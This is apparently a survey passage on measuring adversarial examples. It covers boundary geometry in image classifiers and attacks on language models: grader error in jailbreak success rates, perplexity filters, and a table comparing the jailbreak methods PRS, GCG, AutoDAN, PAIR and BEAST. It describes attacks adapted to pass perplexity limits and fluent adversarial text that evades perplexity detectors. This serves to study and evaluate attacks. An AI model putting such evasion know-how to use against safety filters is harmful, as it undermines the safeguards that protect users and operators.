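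MNIST is harder to search because most of its pixels are already at the limits of their range. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the test digits.

The true label needs to be checked again for the later directions. On the adversarially trained network, perturbations became noticeable at about the twentieth direction. One ship could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, while a horse was still clearly recognizable after a change of length 1.2.

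### How widely a class spreads

Another approach is to measure how much of the input space the network assigns to the wrong class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* does this by starting from random noise and sampling the class's perceptual manifold, the set of inputs the network assigns to that class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples had a participation ratio (a measure of effective dimension) of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images.

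The second estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. It divides the distance to the second by the distance to the first. On a surface with d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds m is

m^(−d)

so half of the ratios exceed 1.035 in 20 dimensions, the estimate for natural images, and 1.0014 in 500, the estimate for the network. The network's figure is a lower bound, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and the estimate was still rising at a million samples.

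Both estimates describe how evenly the samples spread, which is informative but a weaker claim than giving the set's strict dimension. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if one image scores above 0.9, every image close enough to it in any direction does too. The set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even for a robust network. The set of all images that people would call a cat also has 3,072 dimensions, since a photograph with faint noise still shows a cat. The comparison with natural images is between everything the network accepts and photographs alone.

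The paper connects spread to fragility through a simple model. The class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, with its centre placed at random in the unit cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 on average in the square of each coordinate. Each of the D − d directions outside the ellipsoid contributes that amount in full. Within the other d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts.

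With D = 3,072 and radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula gives 11, while the paper reports about 50. The paper's figure is right for an ellipsoid, because the formula treats it as a sphere and ignores its short axes.

Size matters in the formula as much as dimension. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would be at a squared distance of 468, almost as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, many times the length of the perturbations that fool an ordinary network. The model therefore explains why a wider spread brings a class closer, but not why adversarial perturbations are so small.

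The test on real networks used 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. As robust accuracy at 8/255 rose, both dimension estimates fell, although nobody had trained the networks to lower them. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150. A few of their samples looked like real animals. For example, one network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

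The relation isn't tight, however. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so it resisted many attacks even though its classes spread almost as widely as an undefended network's. The test also measured only a correlation across existing models, so it can't establish whether lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

### Whether noisy starting points inflate the dimension

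Random noise varies equally in every direction, so samples that start from noise may keep its spread. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 measured for the ordinary network. The samples in the classes with the highest dimension also hardly moved, since the squared distance from the starting noise to the final image was close to zero. If they had started from photographs and moved as little, their ratio would have stayed close to that of the photographs.

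The result still shows that the class comes close to almost every noise image, since every sample gets a confident answer. But the participation ratio adds little to what the short distance already shows. The two are partly bound to correlate across networks, because samples that stay where they started keep the spread of noise.

The paper gives three checks:

- Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances to the "truck" class, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks. The experimenters didn't recompute the dimension from these starts.
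- CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, gave a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". A string of random letters gave the same result. This rules out an effect of the prompt's meaning, but a ratio inherited from the noise would look the same.
- Estimates from smaller samples kept the networks in the same order, and the participation ratio for CIFAR-10 levelled off by a million samples.

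These checks don't determine how much of the 3,060 comes from the noise. The figures for robust networks are more convincing because their samples started from the same noise, moved much farther and ended with a much narrower spread.

### The amount of boundary nearby

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* measures the boundary itself. The points within ε of a surface form a thin layer whose volume, for small ε, is about 2ε times the surface's area, by a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939. The method picks random points in a region and counts the share that lie within ε of the boundary, so a boundary with more folds gets a higher value. The sampling error doesn't depend on the dimension, and 100,000 points were enough.

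The paper takes measurements in three regions: the whole input space, small cubes around the training images, and small cubes around boundary points on straight lines between images of different classes. The results for the whole space were too noisy to be useful. For convolutional networks, the value around the training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy, while the value around the boundary points generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no regular pattern.

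The method tests whether a point lies within ε of the boundary by taking one step of the fast gradient sign attack. A point counts only if the step crosses the boundary, so the result is a lower bound on how many points lie that close. The values of ε are small, between 0.0003 and 0.003, which limits the errors. Far from the data, the gradients often vanish and the attack stops working.

The value around the training images is an average over cubes, each centred on one image, so the term for a single cube can describe a single input. That term measures how much boundary lies near the input, not how much of the nearby space the model misclassifies. A folded boundary and a flat one can enclose the same volume of errors but have very different values.

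### How much noise a label survives

*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures how often random samples near an input get the same class as the input. An input is (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of its noisy copies get the same label as the input, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on every entry. The γ-persistence is the largest σ up to which the input stays stable. The paper mostly uses γ = 0.7 and finds the persistence by bisection. Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of sampling, but fixes σ and measures the share of noisy copies that get each label.

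For a single flat boundary at distance d, the share of noisy copies that keep their label is Φ(d/σ). This equals 0.7 when σ is 1.9d, so persistence carries the same information as distance. When the boundary isn't flat, the two measures can give different information. A thin spike of errors shortens the distance but contains almost none of the noisy copies, so persistence barely changes.

Adversarial images usually had much lower persistence than natural ones. For a large convolutional network on MNIST, the averages were 0.79 for natural digits and 0.09 for adversarial ones. For VGG16, an older ImageNet network, they were 0.0146 and 0.0011. Adversarial digits had the higher average for a heavily regularised single-layer network, at 12.2 compared with 1.9 for natural ones, because that network was so hard to fool that the attack had to push the digits deep into the wrong class.

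Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along a straight path from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled as another bird. Persistence dropped sharply where the path crossed the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be about the same at equal distances on either side, so they infer that the boundary curves in a way that gives the original class more of the nearby space.

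Persistence doesn't depend on the true label. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of standard deviation σ has a length of about 55σ, so the samples lie far outside the range of ordinary attacks. A change in the model's answer isn't an error if the noise has made the photograph unrecognisable.

### One image under each measure

The boundary around a CIFAR-10 image whose nearest boundary point is 0.3 away could, for example, have one of three shapes: a thin spike, with the nearest flat boundary 0.6 away at right angles to it; a single flat boundary 0.3 away; or 50 flat pieces in perpendicular directions, all 0.3 away. The measures below ignore the limits on pixel values. The boundary share uses a cube that extends 0.2 each way and an L∞ ε of 0.003, which is a Euclidean distance of about 0.13 for a flat boundary with randomly spread weights.

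| Measure | Thin spike | One flat boundary | Fifty flat pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest boundary point | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Median distance along a random line, either way | 49 | 25 | 6.7 |
| Perpendicular directions that reach the boundary within 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Share of nearby points close to the boundary | under 0.01% | 7% | 98% |
| 0.7-persistence | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

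The perpendicular search doesn't distinguish the spike from the flat boundary, because it finds one short path across in both cases. Persistence does distinguish them, but only with enough noise to obscure the photograph. The table has no row for the dimension of the perceptual manifold because that dimension is a property of a class and a network, so it would be the same for every image.

The perpendicular distances are the most useful addition to the boundary distance for grading a single adversarial example, because they concern perturbations small enough for people to check the label. Persistence is more useful when measured from the changed image. A low value means faint noise would usually undo the error, and a high value means the image lies well inside the wrong region.

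## Measuring adversarial text given to language models

The measures described so far assume that an input can change by any amount, however small. Text can't, because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list) with nothing in between. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that a reader can always tell two different texts apart, so text has no clear counterpart to an invisible change. Even the smallest edit can change the meaning, as in the paper's example where replacing one word turns Shakespeare's "summer's day" into a "winter's day".

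A text classifier still has a decision boundary, such as the one between positive and negative reviews. But only scattered points in its input space correspond to real texts, so the nearest point on the boundary usually doesn't correspond to any text. A language model that writes open-ended answers has no fixed set of classes, so it has no boundary until someone decides which answers count as failures.

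### A grader in place of the boundary

A grader, either a person or another model, usually makes that decision after reading the request and the answer. If the grader returns a score, a threshold converts it to yes or no. The boundary is then the set of inputs at which the decision changes, so changing the grader can move the boundary even if the model stays the same.

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) scores attacks on translation models by adding the similarity between the original and changed inputs, from 0 to 1, to the fraction of its quality that the translation loses. A total above 1 means that the output changed more than the input did. In one example, misspelling three French words gave a similarity of 0.81, and the translation lost 0.84 of its quality, for a total of 1.65. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) also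 compares the change in output with the change in input.

Grader errors affect an attack's reported success rate. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) checked several graders against human labels for 2,000 answers. The grader used in the paper flagged 4% of the acceptable answers as harmful and missed 18% of the harmful ones. If 20% of answers are harmful, this grader flags 0.82 × 20 + 0.04 × 80 = 19.6%, which is close to the true rate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If only 1% are harmful, it flags 4.8%, and about five in six of those flags are wrong.

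Repeated attempts make at least one false flag more likely. With a 4% error rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag among 100 acceptable answers is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%. An attack that stops at the first flag would then nearly always appear to succeed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that one grader had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the grader on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. Four other graders performed close to chance on a balanced subset, and adjusting the threshold of one of them didn't help. The graders were sometimes wrong even when they all agreed. These results probably understate the graders' accuracy on answers in general, because the sample excluded the easy refusals that the first grader had passed.

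The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. This removes false alarms but ignores missed failures. Dividing the result by recall, the share of real failures that the grader catches, accounts for those too. On 596 answers with human labels, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found a recall of 0.974 for a specially trained classifier but between 0.06 and 0.65 for three general models used as graders. Precision also depends on how common real failures are, so both figures should come from answers to the attack under study.

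### Counting edits

The simplest substitute for distance is the number of words or characters that differ. Changing "summer" to "winter" takes one word edit or four character edits. Changing it to "5umm3r" takes one word edit or two character edits, but a reader can still read it as "summer". Neither count shows that only the first change alters the meaning.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people read reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave a review its original label, but reviews with more changes looked more suspicious and less clear. The count is therefore better at predicting whether readers will notice a change than whether the review keeps its true label.

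Counting shared character sequences works somewhat better than counting shared word sequences. Michel and colleagues compared both kinds of score with human ratings of similarity in meaning. The character-based score, chrF, had a correlation with the ratings of 0.586 for French sentences and 0.497 for English ones. BLEU, a common word-based score, had correlations of 0.415 and 0.357. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

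### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to represent a word or sentence. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Attacks often keep a change to the text if this cosine stays above a threshold.

Morris and colleagues raised the thresholds to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences, the levels at which people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved meaning. With these thresholds and a grammar checker, the success rate of one attack on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The second figure may be too low, because strict thresholds also reject some changes that preserve meaning.

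A high similarity threshold doesn't guarantee that a substitution preserves meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that replacing words with their opposites lowered sentence similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the two. Word embeddings designed to keep opposites apart distinguished them from synonyms almost perfectly, but were poor at detecting synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, such as "urge" for "recommend" in a film review.

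*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a deployed check meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.9608, far above the check's threshold of 0.60. The problem is that reversing an instruction often takes changing only one word, while a faithful rewrite may replace nearly all of them. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a negated sentence had a similarity of 0.98 to the original, while a harmless rewording scored 0.96.

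Embeddings carry some information about meaning. Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best of nine embedding configurations scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test sets were small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording.

*PerturbScore* (2023) trains a model to match word changes to sizes of continuous perturbation. This gives text a numerical budget like the one for images, but still doesn't show whether a change within the budget preserves the true label.

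### Judging meaning directly

The most direct approach is to ask people whether the change preserves the meaning. Morris and colleagues recommend asking about meaning rather than similarity because people may call two sentences "similar" even when the one word that differs is crucial. They require an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, and two well-known attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

Preserving a text's meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving its label. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original, but they also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks seem to account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimates that 96% to 99% of the examples from four attacks do not preserve meaning. Both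 results can be right, because a garbled review may still be recognisably negative.

Language models now make many of these judgements. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses kappa to measure agreement between raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 150 examples, a model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with another, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.634. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for one human rater, but its judgements can't be treated as settled true labels.

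A model used to check whether two texts are equivalent may also err mostly by accepting pairs that aren't. In *SECA* (2025), the model accepted every pair that either of two people considered equivalent, but one person rejected 23% of the pairs it accepted and the other rejected 32%. An attack that relies on such a check could therefore collect many examples whose meaning has changed.

### Computation

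Another measure is how much computation an attack needs to find an input that works. Researchers count this in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual arithmetic steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the FLOPs used by the target model, the grader and any model that helps to write the inputs. Unlike running time, this total doesn't depend on the hardware.

The amount of computation needed to find an adversarial text measures how hard the search is, so it has no direct relation to how people judge the text's meaning. It also depends on the search method. Morris and colleagues compared methods under the same restrictions and found that one succeeded on 10.6% of film reviews with an average of 27 queries to the model, while another succeeded on 12.0% with an average of 4,432. As with boundary distance, a known attack gives only an upper bound, because a better method might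 need less computation.

### Perplexity as distance from natural text

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T))^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, its reciprocal is 10,000, and the fourth root of that is 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens at each step. Some papers report the natural logarithm instead, which here is 2.3.

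If the third token were 1,000 times less likely, the perplexity would rise from 10 to 56. In a text of 40 tokens, the same change would raise it by only 19%. Checking short stretches separately prevents a long ordinary passage from hiding a strange one.

Perplexity is the text counterpart of an image's distance from the data manifold, but it is closer to a density score because it doesn't identify a nearest natural text. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) stresses that perplexity also doesn't measure meaning. "Withhold the drug" and "administer the drug" can both be fluent despite their opposite meanings.

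Low perplexity doesn't always mean good writing. Among the passages compared in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), one made up of repetitions had among the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence with an unusual word had the highest.

### The N-gram threat model

A threat model defines what an attacker may do. Boreiko and colleagues wanted one that would allow a fair comparison of attacks on different language models. They used counts of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text rather than perplexity computed by the target model, because each model has its own perplexity scale. The probability of a token is the number of times it follows the previous token, divided by the number of times the previous token occurs, with a small correction for pairs that never occur.

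A text is allowed if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276. This limit was set to accept 99.9% of ordinary text. The limit is very lenient, since guessing evenly among the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens would give a lower perplexity of 32,000.

They compared five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 harmful requests. The table shows the average success rates before the limit and after they adapted each attack to it.

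| Attack | Designed to produce fluent text | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

Before the attacks were adapted to the limit, it blocked nearly all the successes of PRS and GCG, which would have made the fluent attacks look strongest. Adapting the attacks restored the original order. PRS's lead is far too large to come from grader error, but some of the lowest success rates on individual models, between 1% and 4%, are no higher than the grader's 4% false-flag rate.

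Boreiko and colleagues also tested limits based on the target model's own perplexity. The adapted PRS attack succeeded on 62% of requests under both kinds of limit, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the limit used the target model's perplexity. Someone testing with little computation could therefore conclude that a model is safer when the attack only needs more computation to succeed.

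The perplexity limit rejects requests that are too unlike the texts used for counting, which were mostly English. It rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, 29% of the German translations, 69% of the Finnish ones, and none of the Chinese or Korean ones. The Finnish requests were ordinary language, so a high perplexity should be compared with the perplexity of natural text of the same kind.

### Newer tests of perplexity

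Perplexity distinguishes adversarial text from ordinary text well when the adversarial text is obviously strange. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that perplexity almost perfectly separated real users' queries from 128 unnatural queries designed to identify a particular model.

Detecting adversarial text by its high perplexity works poorly when the text is fluent. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested this method on adversarial documents from three collections, with scores of 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197, where 0.5 is chance. The last score is below chance because the adversarial documents were more predictable than the genuine financial texts, with an average perplexity of 11.4 compared with 20.1.

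Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead for a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token. On one model, their method scored 0.88 at distinguishing adversarial prompts from ordinary prompts chosen to control for perplexity. About 80% of its alarms fell within the adversarial part of the text, compared with 17% to 46% when perplexity was measured over short stretches of text. All these tests compare a score with a text's origin, rather than with people's judgments of how natural the text sounds.

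### Which classes carry over from images

The on-manifold class carries over best to text. Its counterpart is a text that reads naturally and keeps its true label but still makes the model fail. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019) builds such examples for both images and text by making changes within a learned manifold. Off-manifold examples correspond loosely to texts with unusually high perplexity. Splitting a perturbation into parts along and away from the manifold has no counterpart in text, because most points between two token embeddings don't correspond to any text.

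The finer types (outlying, in a pocket and at the border) require a predicted class and a distance to its boundary. They can apply to the internal features of a text classifier, but not to open-ended answers. A grader's score can show that an answer was close to the threshold, but not how much the input would have had to change to alter the verdict.

Deviation angles and types 0, 1 and 2 apply only to linear text classifiers, and even there a mirror image may contain some word a negative number of times. Two other kinds of failure do apply to language models. In one, the model answers a meaningless input confidently, and in the other, the true label changes but the model's answer stays the same. The check that accepted "administer the study drug" in place of "withhold the study drug" failed in the second way, so the changed instruction isn't an adversarial example, however small the edit.
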